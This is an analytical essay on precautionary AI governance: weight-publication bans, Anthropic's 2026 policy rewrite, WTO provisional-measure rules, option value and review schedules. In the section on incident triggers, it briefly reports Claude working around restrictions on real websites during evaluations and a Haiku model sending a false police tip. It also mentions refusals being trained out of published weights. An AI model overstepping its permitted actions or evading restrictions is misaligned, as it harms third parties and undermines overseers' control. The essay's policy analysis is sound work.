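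Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a frontier model. Tests cannot rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a regulator is considering a ban on publication. The ban has a legitimate aim, which is to prevent mass deaths, and the threat is more than conjecture because it has a known mechanism.

The ban is suitable only if it can reduce the danger, which depends on the model's marginal risk. Keeping the model private achieves very little if anyone can already download an equally capable one, but a ban could achieve a great deal when the model is well ahead of everything available, at least until someone else catches up.

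Marginal risk can stay small while total risk grows. If each of ten releases raises the danger by 10% over what was available just before it, the danger ends up about 2.6 times as high as at the start. And if two companies publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make no difference, even though withdrawing both would reduce the danger. A regulator should therefore compare a model with what would remain available if the rule applied to everyone, as well as with what rivals have already released.

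A permanent ban on publishing a model's weights is proportionate only if no milder measure would protect as well. The developer could train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to reverse, but someone with the missing data might restore the ability. Neither measure clearly protects as well as a ban. A temporary bar on publication probably would while testing continued. During the delay, the developer could offer the model through its own servers with filters, which would keep most of the benefits for ordinary users, and approved researchers could study the weights under security controls. A delay with filtered access is therefore preferable to a permanent ban on publication, and a ban on the model itself would be disproportionate if the filters work.

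Even delaying a model's release has disadvantages. Researchers without approved access cannot examine the model, small firms cannot adapt it to their needs, and customers remain dependent on the developer. Some customers may switch to a less careful supplier's model, which could create more danger than the restriction removes. These disadvantages are proportionate if the model is well ahead of its rivals and might help cause mass deaths, but not if it can barely write a correct chemistry essay.

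Supporters of the "innovation principle" worry that regulators pass over this last question too quickly. The European Risk Forum, a think tank with business backing, proposed the principle in 2013 as a counterweight to precaution. Under it, policymakers should assess the effect on innovation whenever they consider new rules. A duty to count lost benefits is sensible, but it adds little to the Commission's existing requirement to examine costs and benefits. If the principle meant that innovations must be allowed unless the regulator proves harm, it would shift the burden of proof back to the government.

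### The EU advisers' statement

The European Commission's chief scientific advisors and its ethics group for science and technology proposed a graduated approach in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk applications "progress more rapidly", but ask for stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards when a deployment is "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse".

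Because of the "or", a deployment that is hard to undo would need more scrutiny even if nobody had shown that it was high-risk. Examples include publishing model weights and replacing a public registry with an AI system after dismissing the staff who could run the old one. The extra caution makes sense because when a deployment is reversible, developers can correct mistakes once they discover them, so they can learn from use with less harm.

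DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists four recommendations from the advisers' statement: strong rules, a pace that matches the danger, a system for safety and continuous learning, and the ability for Europe to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Independent evaluation would help wherever the burden of proof falls. A government needs its own evidence if it must show that a system is dangerous, and it needs someone who can find flaws in the developer's argument if the developer must show that the system is safe.

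The advisers call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for development and deployment, yet also ask for a proportionate, risk-based approach. Taken literally, an absolute prerequisite would rule out weighing safety against other goals. A requirement that scales with risk is more workable, but regulators would still have to decide how much testing is enough for each kind of deployment. The advisers' statement does not bind the Commission.

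### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Both the burden of proof and the disadvantages of acting alone were at issue when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the promise behind the old policy's if-then commitments was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

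| Subject | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and release | No general commitment to pause |
| Weapons help for people with basic training | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better, whatever competitors do |
| Protection of weights against state-level theft | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
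| Models that automate AI research | An affirmative case that risks are acceptable | A "strong argument", as a recommendation to the industry |

The old commitment was always conditional. Its 2024 version had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act. But many people thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

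Anthropic added published safety goals, regular reports on its models' risks, and a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, without weakening its existing protections. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for instance, reports that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early.

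### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective-action problem, in which each party acting alone gets a worse result than all of them could get together. The argument has four steps:

1. The total risk depends on all frontier developers, not on one.
2. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards, others might carry on with weaker ones.
3. The developer that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.
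4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It also gave a practical reason in its announcement. The strictest security standard it had considered, protection against the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" according to the research organisation RAND, and would probably need help from national security agencies. Promising to meet that standard would therefore be a weak precaution.

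The first two steps are sound. The third depends on a comparison that Anthropic is badly placed to make impartially, because it has to believe that its presence at the frontier does more good than harm. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a pause by the leader might slow its rivals a little as well as let them catch up. The conclusion depends on the size of each effect, which is unknown.

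Anthropic's new policy keeps some commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

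These two cases leave out the most likely one, in which a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. The rewrite changed the burden of proof when there is such uncertainty. Under the old policy, doubt about Anthropic's own model was enough to trigger stricter safeguards, as it did for Claude Opus 4. The new policy commits the company to a delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it can proceed when it is unsure about them. Anthropic may still choose to pause, and it promises to "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

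Anthropic places some limits on arguments from marginal risk. If it relies on one when the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve the risk report. These are useful checks on careless reasoning, but they don't stop total risk from rising if every company relies on the same kind of argument.

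### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but argue that dropping the pause makes the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely. Because a pause would have cost Anthropic money, it would have been a credible warning to governments. Governments could much more easily ignore a report that describes the risk as unacceptable while the company keeps selling the model. Williams and Freund also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

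They point out that Anthropic could have kept more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should press harder for regulation. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. That is a fair defence of dropping a promise, but it is less persuasive as a defence of making the promise sound firmer than it was for more than two years.

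Others doubt that companies should make these decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive called for the race to slow down. A leading company could benefit from rules that slow everyone and preserve its lead, even if its concern is genuine.

The October draft bill made the call for collective action less credible. Anthropic's policy envisions third parties deciding which safety arguments are adequate, but Hashim notes that under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Cimino replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed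 of AI progress.

Anthropic's delay to its next training run, announced with that proposal, shows that a leading developer can slow down alone for at least a few weeks. This weakens any claim that competition makes restraint impossible for a company, and it suggests that Anthropic could have kept a commitment to short delays while leaving longer ones to governments. It doesn't refute the collective-action argument, which concerns longer pauses while rivals keep going.

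## Why precautionary measures are provisional

Governments and companies take precautions because they lack evidence, so the case for a precaution changes as evidence arrives. For example, a convincing study that found no danger in Claude Opus 4 would have removed the reason for Anthropic's stricter safeguards, and one that confirmed the danger would have made them ordinary safety rules. A restriction of this kind is provisional, meaning that officials or developers adopt it on incomplete evidence, on condition that they look for more evidence and review it.

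The European Commission's guidance of 2000 sets two tests for keeping a provisional measure. The data must still be "inadequate, imprecise or inconclusive", and the risk must still be too high to impose on society. If the data become conclusive and confirm a serious danger, officials can regulate without relying on the precautionary principle. If the data remain inconclusive but the risk now looks acceptable, they should relax the measure without waiting for certainty. The acceptable level of risk is a political judgement, so a measure can also lose its basis if society becomes willing to accept more risk.

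The Commission ties how long a measure lasts to the state of knowledge rather than to a fixed period. A two-year restriction could still be justified after two years if nobody has learned anything new, or become unjustified after two months because of a good study. Officials might prolong a measure by neglecting the research, so the Commission adds that tight budgets and other political priorities do not excuse long delays in getting results or amending the measure.

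### The four conditions in trade law

Much of the Commission's rule comes from the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which governs restrictions that countries adopt to protect human, animal or plant health from risks such as pests and contaminated food. Such a restriction must normally rest on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows a country to act provisionally without one. In a 2008 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the WTO Appellate Body set out four conditions, two for adopting a provisional measure and two for keeping it:

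1. The scientific evidence is insufficient, meaning too thin for an adequate risk assessment. Disagreement among scientists is not enough, because a country can base an assessment on a respected minority view.
2. The country relies on the available information. There must be some sign of a risk, and a rational connection between that sign and the measure.
3. The country seeks the missing information. It should be able to name the gaps and the steps it will take to fill them, but it need not guarantee results.
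4. The country reviews the measure within a reasonable time, which depends partly on how hard the information is to get.

The agreement does not cover restrictions on AI models, but a regulator could easily adopt the same conditions. If the regulator held back a model that might help people build weapons, it would have to say which experiment was missing, what it was doing to get the experiment done, and when it would review the results.

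The first condition also prevents a government from prolonging a measure by always asking for one more study. The Appellate Body pointed out that more research is always possible, and that this alone does not make the existing evidence insufficient.

### Japan's fruit tests

Japan once argued that a measure in force for 48 years was provisional. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, it banned imports of apples, cherries and several other fruits unless the exporting country had an effective quarantine treatment. Even after Japan accepted a treatment for one variety of apple, it demanded new tests for every other variety. The United States challenged the extra tests, and a WTO panel and the Appellate Body found that Japan had not done the research and review that Article 5.7 requires.

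The case raised the question of what should happen to a restriction when a government neglects its research. In the Appellate Body's view, a country that fails any one of the four conditions loses the protection of Article 5.7 and may then have to withdraw the measure. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, calls this result perverse, because the original reason for the measure may be as strong as ever. Once Article 5.7 no longer applies, the country must also base its measure on a full risk assessment, which it cannot do while the evidence is insufficient. Lang would leave the restriction in force, treat the failure to do the research as a separate breach, and require the country to carry it out.

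The United States had argued that a reading like this would let countries keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang replies that the first two conditions still limit abuse, and that better supervision could enforce the duty to do research. Lang has the better argument when harms are severe and irreversible, since the public should not lose protection because officials missed a deadline. The threat of losing the measure is more useful when a restriction is costly and the harm is moderate, because few outsiders can force a government to pay for a study.

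### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that postponing an irreversible decision can be worthwhile even for someone who does not mind risk. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a tract of land that can be preserved or developed in each of two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, while preserving it leaves the choice open until more is known. The gain from postponing an irreversible step in order to learn more is called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest that could become farmland.

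The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose a developer can publish now or wait one period for a study, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If the model is harmless, publication gains 10 per period over two periods. If it is dangerous, publication loses 100 in total, regardless of when the developer publishes.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 |
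| Wait for a conclusive study | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Wait for a study that catches 80% of dangers and raises no false alarms | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 7 |
| Wait for a study that tells nothing | 0 |

If the study is conclusive, the developer releases the model only if it is harmless, giving up the first period's gain but avoiding any chance of the loss. If the study is uninformative, the chance of danger is still 10%, and only one period of gains is left. Releasing then would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the developer does better never to release, which is worth 0. Delay is therefore worthwhile only when it produces information, and in this example waiting is better than immediate release only if the study detects more than 90% of dangers.

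An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that ignored the option to wait would support immediate release, because the release has an expected value of 8, which is above 0. Immediate release has a positive expected value as long as the chance of danger is below one in six, or about 17%. But waiting for a conclusive study is better whenever that chance is above one in eleven, or about 9%, so between those two figures the ordinary analysis supports a release that should wait.

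The argument favours postponing whichever step is harder to undo, which is not always adopting the new technology. The OECD chapter considers the claim that governments should put off expensive climate measures until the science improves. Waiting avoids spending unrecoverable money on measures that may prove unnecessary, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, so both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. A government that waits for better evidence before regulating AI has the same problem if developers publish dangerous model weights in the meantime.

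### When expected learning favours less precaution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting to learn more does not necessarily mean a society should be more cautious now. In its model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has accumulated over two periods. Between the periods, scientists report on the toxicity. The paper compares two societies that differ only in how informative they expect this report to be.

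The prospect of better information affects how much people should consume now in three ways. First, if they cannot remove past pollution, they should be more cautious so that they have room to react to bad news. The other two effects arise even if pollution can be removed. People who will know more can make better choices later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their future consumption will also vary more with what they learn, which gives prudent people a reason to save more now.

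Which effect is larger depends on *v*, the function that describes how much people value consumption. Its absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and its absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. If the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, and nothing is irreversible, better information reduces first-period consumption when *P* is greater than 2*A* and increases it when *P* is less than 2*A*.

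Economists often assume that relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. If a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls to a half when γ is 1 and to a quarter when γ is 2. Under this assumption, *P* exceeds 2*A* only if γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues simulated values of γ above and below 1. With γ at 0.5, moving from no information to the best information they considered cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when they added irreversibility. With γ at 2 and no irreversibility, better information raised consumption. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so nobody knows which case describes real societies.

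This undermines the general claim that society should take more precautions now because science will progress. Gollier and Treich conclude elsewhere that the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis". The case for waiting in the weights example still holds, and risk aversion would strengthen it, because immediate release risks a loss of 100 and waiting for a conclusive study avoids that risk.

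### Harms that appear only in use

The study in the example can be completed without anyone using the model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, and find that society should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms show up only when people use a technology, so society cannot learn about them by delaying adoption.

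Suppose a product gains 10 per period if it is harmless and loses 40 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 25%. One period of use is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, which would be a reason to hold back if use ended there. If that period shows whether the product is harmful, and the developer can then withdraw a harmful one, the second period is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and the two together are worth 5. If the developer cannot withdraw it, the two periods are worth −5.

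Gans's argument strongly supports releasing a chatbot through servers that its developer can switch off, but only weakly supports publishing weights, although Gans finds that a small first step can sometimes be worthwhile even when nobody can reverse it. The argument also requires the harm in the first period to be bearable, so it doesn't justify releasing a model to find out whether it helps people start pandemics.

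Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They propose an adaptive speed limit, where a regulator caps how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. In their model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how much the developer knows or stands to gain. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway, which matters because a developer that expects the regulator to give in will plan for it. The model assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly and work out the best path from its own information, neither of which any AI regulator can yet do.

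The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Researchers may learn more about safety from stronger models, and what they learn from today's models may not carry over to them. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), half of what researchers know survives each unit of progress in capability, so only an eighth is left after three units. That favours a later pause. But a later pause leaves people less protected in the meantime, and an early one is best if earlier lessons still apply and researchers learn no more from stronger models.

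### What happens if nobody acts

Lawmakers can make a rule provisional in several ways. The differences are clearest when the responsible officials do nothing.

| Provision | How it works | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Officials must reassess the rule by a date or after an event | The rule stays in force |
| Sunset clause | The rule lapses on a date unless lawmakers renew it | The restriction ends |
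| Moratorium with conditions for lifting | The activity is forbidden until someone shows that the conditions are met | The ban continues |
| Time-limited permit | The developer may proceed until a date, then needs a new permit | The permission ends |

The default also determines which side must act. Under a sunset clause, the rule's supporters must assemble the evidence and the votes to renew it, so its opponents can win by stalling. A review clause reverses these positions, because the rule stays in force unless its opponents make the case for change.

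A moratorium works only if someone can meet its conditions. The 2023 open letter that Gans quotes asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months" and to write protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no rule for ending it if the protocols were not ready. It may also be impossible to prove a frontier model safe beyond reasonable doubt, and a moratorium that required such proof would then be a permanent ban.

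Time-limited permits have the advantage of producing evidence. Von Schomberg's *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges* (2006) lists limited licences and monitoring among the measures that help authorities learn, and says that categorical bans may hinder learning, though they are sometimes justified. A six-month permit to serve a few thousand monitored users would generate data for the next decision, whereas under a moratorium that evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

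Whether a rule should continue or lapse by default depends on which mistake would be worse. A review clause is safer for a rule against publishing dangerous model weights, because a lapse of even one day could cause permanent damage. A sunset clause suits an expensive restriction on a product that its developer can recall, because a mistaken lapse is repairable. Lawmakers could also combine the two, for example by setting a date for the rule to lapse but allowing one extension of a few months if a required study is late.

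### Rules that only tighten and reviews that only loosen

Critics of precaution fear that temporary rules become permanent, as Japan's fruit tests nearly did. Officials have a reason to keep such rules, because they may be blamed for a disaster if they lift one too early, while few people notice the benefits lost by keeping it. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want a rule kept so that new competitors bear the same cost.

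Supporters of strict rules fear the opposite, that every review will loosen the rules. Developers can afford to send experts to each review, while most of the people at risk do not know about it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general commitment to pause gives this fear some support.

Even honest reviewers can loosen a rule by mistake if they look only at the latest study. Suppose a model is dangerous and each yearly study independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A regulator that lifts its restriction after the first clean result has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of lifting it within five years. Looking only at the latest study can also lead to needless restrictions. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, a regulator that acts on the first alarm has about a 23% chance of restricting it within five years. Reviewers can avoid many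 of these errors by weighing each new study together with all the earlier ones.

### Evidence for relaxing a rule

The simple formula given earlier for the evidence threshold implies that the same threshold applies to imposing and lifting a restriction. If a regulator should restrict a model when the chance of danger is above 1%, it should lift the restriction when the chance falls below 1%.

Irreversibility is the main reason to require different evidence for imposing and lifting a precaution. A regulator that wrongly keeps a ban on publishing model weights can lift it next year, but it cannot recover weights that have been published. Lifting the ban should therefore take stronger evidence than imposing it. The case for different thresholds is much weaker for a filter that the developer can switch back on within an hour. A small gap is still useful there, because developers cannot plan around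 a rule that is imposed and lifted with each new study.

Reconsidering a precaution should take less evidence than changing it. In the dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Union argued that new studies had cast doubt on older assessments of five hormones. The WTO panel demanded a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the "fundamental precepts" of existing knowledge. Lang criticised this test as far too demanding, and the WTO Appellate Body later rejected it as too inflexible. The Appellate Body held that marginal advances are not enough, but that new evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the older evidence still supports a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. The ruling was about adopting provisional measures, but the same standard would work well for deciding when to reconsider an AI restriction, whether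 the new evidence is reassuring or alarming.

A clean test result should count towards relaxing a rule only to the extent that the test was likely to detect a real danger. If the chance of danger starts at 10%, a clean result lowers it to about 2% when the study catches 80% of dangers, but only to about 9% when it catches 10% of them. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices had too few successes to exclude a large benefit from AI, so it is weak grounds for removing biological filters. A year without incidents is also weak grounds if the filters were running all year, because they may have prevented incidents.

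New evidence about a rule can also justify relaxing it, even if the danger is real. A ban on publishing a model's weights, for example, does much less to reduce the danger once an equally capable model is public. And if a filter turns out to block thousands of legitimate vaccine researchers, it does more harm than the regulator assumed, so a higher probability of danger is needed to justify it.

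## How reassessment schedules are set

Whoever builds a review into a precaution has to decide what the review will cover and what will trigger it. Four things can change after the precaution is adopted. The system changes when its developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. A safeguard weakens when attackers find a way around it, even if the underlying model stays the same. A rule can come to cover systems it wasn't meant for, as a legal definition of "frontier model" does once ordinary models exceed its computing threshold. Knowledge also changes with each new study, even if the system, safeguard and rule stay the same.

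The four change at very different speeds. An attacker may defeat a filter in an afternoon, while a legislature can take two years to amend a definition. A single review date for all of them would be far too late for the filter or far too early for the law, so most schedules cover only one or two.

### Dates, events and measurements

A reassessment trigger, which starts a new assessment, can be a date, an event or a measured capability.

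Scheduled reviews can catch problems that nobody suspects. A filter that lets through slightly more each month may never cause a noticeable incident, but a scheduled test can reveal the decline. However, problems that arise between reviews can go unnoticed until the next one, and frequent deadlines can lead to poor reviews. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a full round of tests every three months. On its policy page, Anthropic admits that it finished one round three days late and that some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. The missing techniques suggest that haste was a real problem, although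 a company that merely found testing inconvenient could give the same explanation.

An incident can prompt a review outside the regular schedule. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A capability threshold would probably have missed the problem, because a model can fill in web forms without any dangerous new skill.

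An event trigger depends on someone noticing the event. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and according to Fortune's October coverage, the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, which get the least attention under schedules built around the most capable ones. Legal deadlines don't solve the detection problem. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

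Measured capability is the most direct trigger because it is what people are worried about, but it is also the hardest to use. Developers at first relied on a stand-in called effective compute, which is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In December 2023, OpenAI planned to test its models at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's early policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind, in its first framework from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

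These multiples are easier to compare as periods of time. To illustrate a normal pace of progress, Anthropic's current policy uses the example of a year in which computing and efficiency each grow threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute doubles in about four months, quadruples in under eight months and grows sixfold in just under ten. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, so it can plan the tests. But effective compute measures what went into a model, and two models with the same amount can have different capabilities.

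Testing for the ability itself requires deciding when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold for models that automate AI research in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It decided, for example, that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed.

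It is easier to compare a new model with an earlier one than with a distant danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it still did not think that model had crossed the threshold. The weakness of this trigger is that the developer itself judges whether a new model clearly exceeds the earlier one.

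A measured trigger can also prompt closer review without imposing new safeguards. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own was a threshold for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company changed it to a "checkpoint", which leads to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. A false alarm is then much less disruptive, so the company can set a checkpoint lower than a threshold that requires stricter safeguards.

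### The schedules in force

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026) amends Article 111 and then Article 113, which leaves the Act's review article, Article 112, unchanged. The dates below for the Act come from Osborne Clarke's consolidated version, and those for the EU's voluntary code of practice come from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

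Two international efforts reassess the state of knowledge about AI rather than individual AI systems. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it for an annual summary report.

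| Schedule | What it reassesses | Regular interval | What can bring a review forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | One year | No set trigger |
| EU AI Act | The law as a whole | First report by August 2029, then every four years | No set trigger |
| EU code of practice | A developer's safety framework | 12 months | Serious incidents, near misses, material changes in risk or development |
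| EU code of practice | The report on each of a developer's most capable models | Six months, with exceptions | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk |
| SB 53 | A large developer's safety framework | One year | Criteria that the developer chooses |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Updates "as appropriate" |
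| SB 53 | Definitions of the models and developers covered | One year, from January 1, 2027 | No set trigger |
| Anthropic's policy | Models and their safeguards | Three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model; discovery of significantly greater risk in an internal one |
| International AI Safety Report | State of knowledge | About a year | Interim updates |
| UN scientific panel | State of knowledge | One year | Further briefs, if the panel issues them |

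Laws schedule reassessments almost entirely by the calendar, with little reference to measured capability. This is reasonable for the structure of a law, because companies need to know what the rules will be and lawmakers need some experience of a rule before they can judge it. The first partial reports under the AI Act will have little experience to draw on. One of them, on whether to extend the areas of high-risk use and how well supervision works, is due by August 2, 2028. After the 2026 postponement, the duties for listed high-risk uses begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products begin on the day the report is due. The Commission will therefore have at most eight months of evidence on the listed uses and none on the products.

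The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, four years before the first report on the whole Act is due. The Commission can adjust who must comply before then by changing the computing threshold, now 10²⁵ operations, without new legislation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged it to consider doing so. They had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They also recommended that the Commission review the code itself about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to evaluate codes of practice "regularly" but set no interval.

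California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers were covered. Under the later version, the legislature decides whether to act on the department's guidance, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

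The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments through June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If the report appears on its due date, those comments will be at least seven months old. The department can and should add newer evidence of its own, because OpenAI alone released at least two major models in that time.

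The EU code comes closest to combining all three kinds of trigger. Developers that sign it must run light tests throughout a model's life, at points they define by time, computing, stage of development or the number of users with access. In each model's report, they must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and update the report if any of them occurs. Naming these conditions in advance makes them harder to explain away later. A near miss involving a competitor's similar model can also require an update. If a developer changes its model enough to need a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

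A developer can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The second exception saves the developer from reassessing a model that will soon be surpassed, but people may keep using that model for years. After the skipped update, only an event or a change to the model is likely to prompt another review.

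Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers the company's models and safeguards as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Release dates alone would leave a gap here, because a model can affect the company's own research long before customers see it. As in California, though, the 30 days start when the company makes its finding. If it makes that finding three months after it starts using a model, it can publish the analysis a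 month later and still be on time.

SB 53 requires developers as large as OpenAI and Google to review their frameworks every year, regardless of their own policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also commits the company to a review at least once a year. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework addresses the timing of tests more directly. It sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level to flag that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

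### Working out an interval

The alert threshold implies a calculation that any developer or regulator can do. Suppose that a capability doubles every *T* months, that today's best model is a factor *k* below the danger level, and that new safeguards take *L* months to prepare. The capability needs log₂(*k*) doublings to reach the danger level, which takes *T* × log₂(*k*) months. The safeguards must be ready by then, so the next review is due within

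*T* × log₂(*k*) − *L* months.

If the model's capability is a quarter of the danger level, it will reach that level after two doublings. With *L* at three months, the review is due within five months if the capability doubles every four months, and within 11 months if it doubles every seven.

Both doubling times have some basis. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its method and put the doubling time for models since 2023 at a little over four months. A reviewer who trusted the older figure would have waited about twice as long as the newer one allows. Since a late review can do more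 damage than an early one, it makes sense to use the shortest doubling time that the evidence supports.

The result is the latest possible date for the review. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold in the five months before the review. The model is then within a factor of 1.7 of the danger level and will reach it in three months, which is exactly the time the safeguards need. If the review is late or wrong, there is no time for another. Reviewing after two and a half months, half the interval, would leave time for a second attempt.

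The formula also works in reverse, to check a schedule that someone has already set. If reviews are *I* months apart, a model needs to be at least a factor of 2 to the power (*I* + *L*)/*T* below the danger level at each review for the next one to come in time. With *L* again at three months, the required distances are:

| Time between reviews | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 7 months |
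|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 13 times | 4.4 times |
| 4 years | About 6,900 times | About 160 times |

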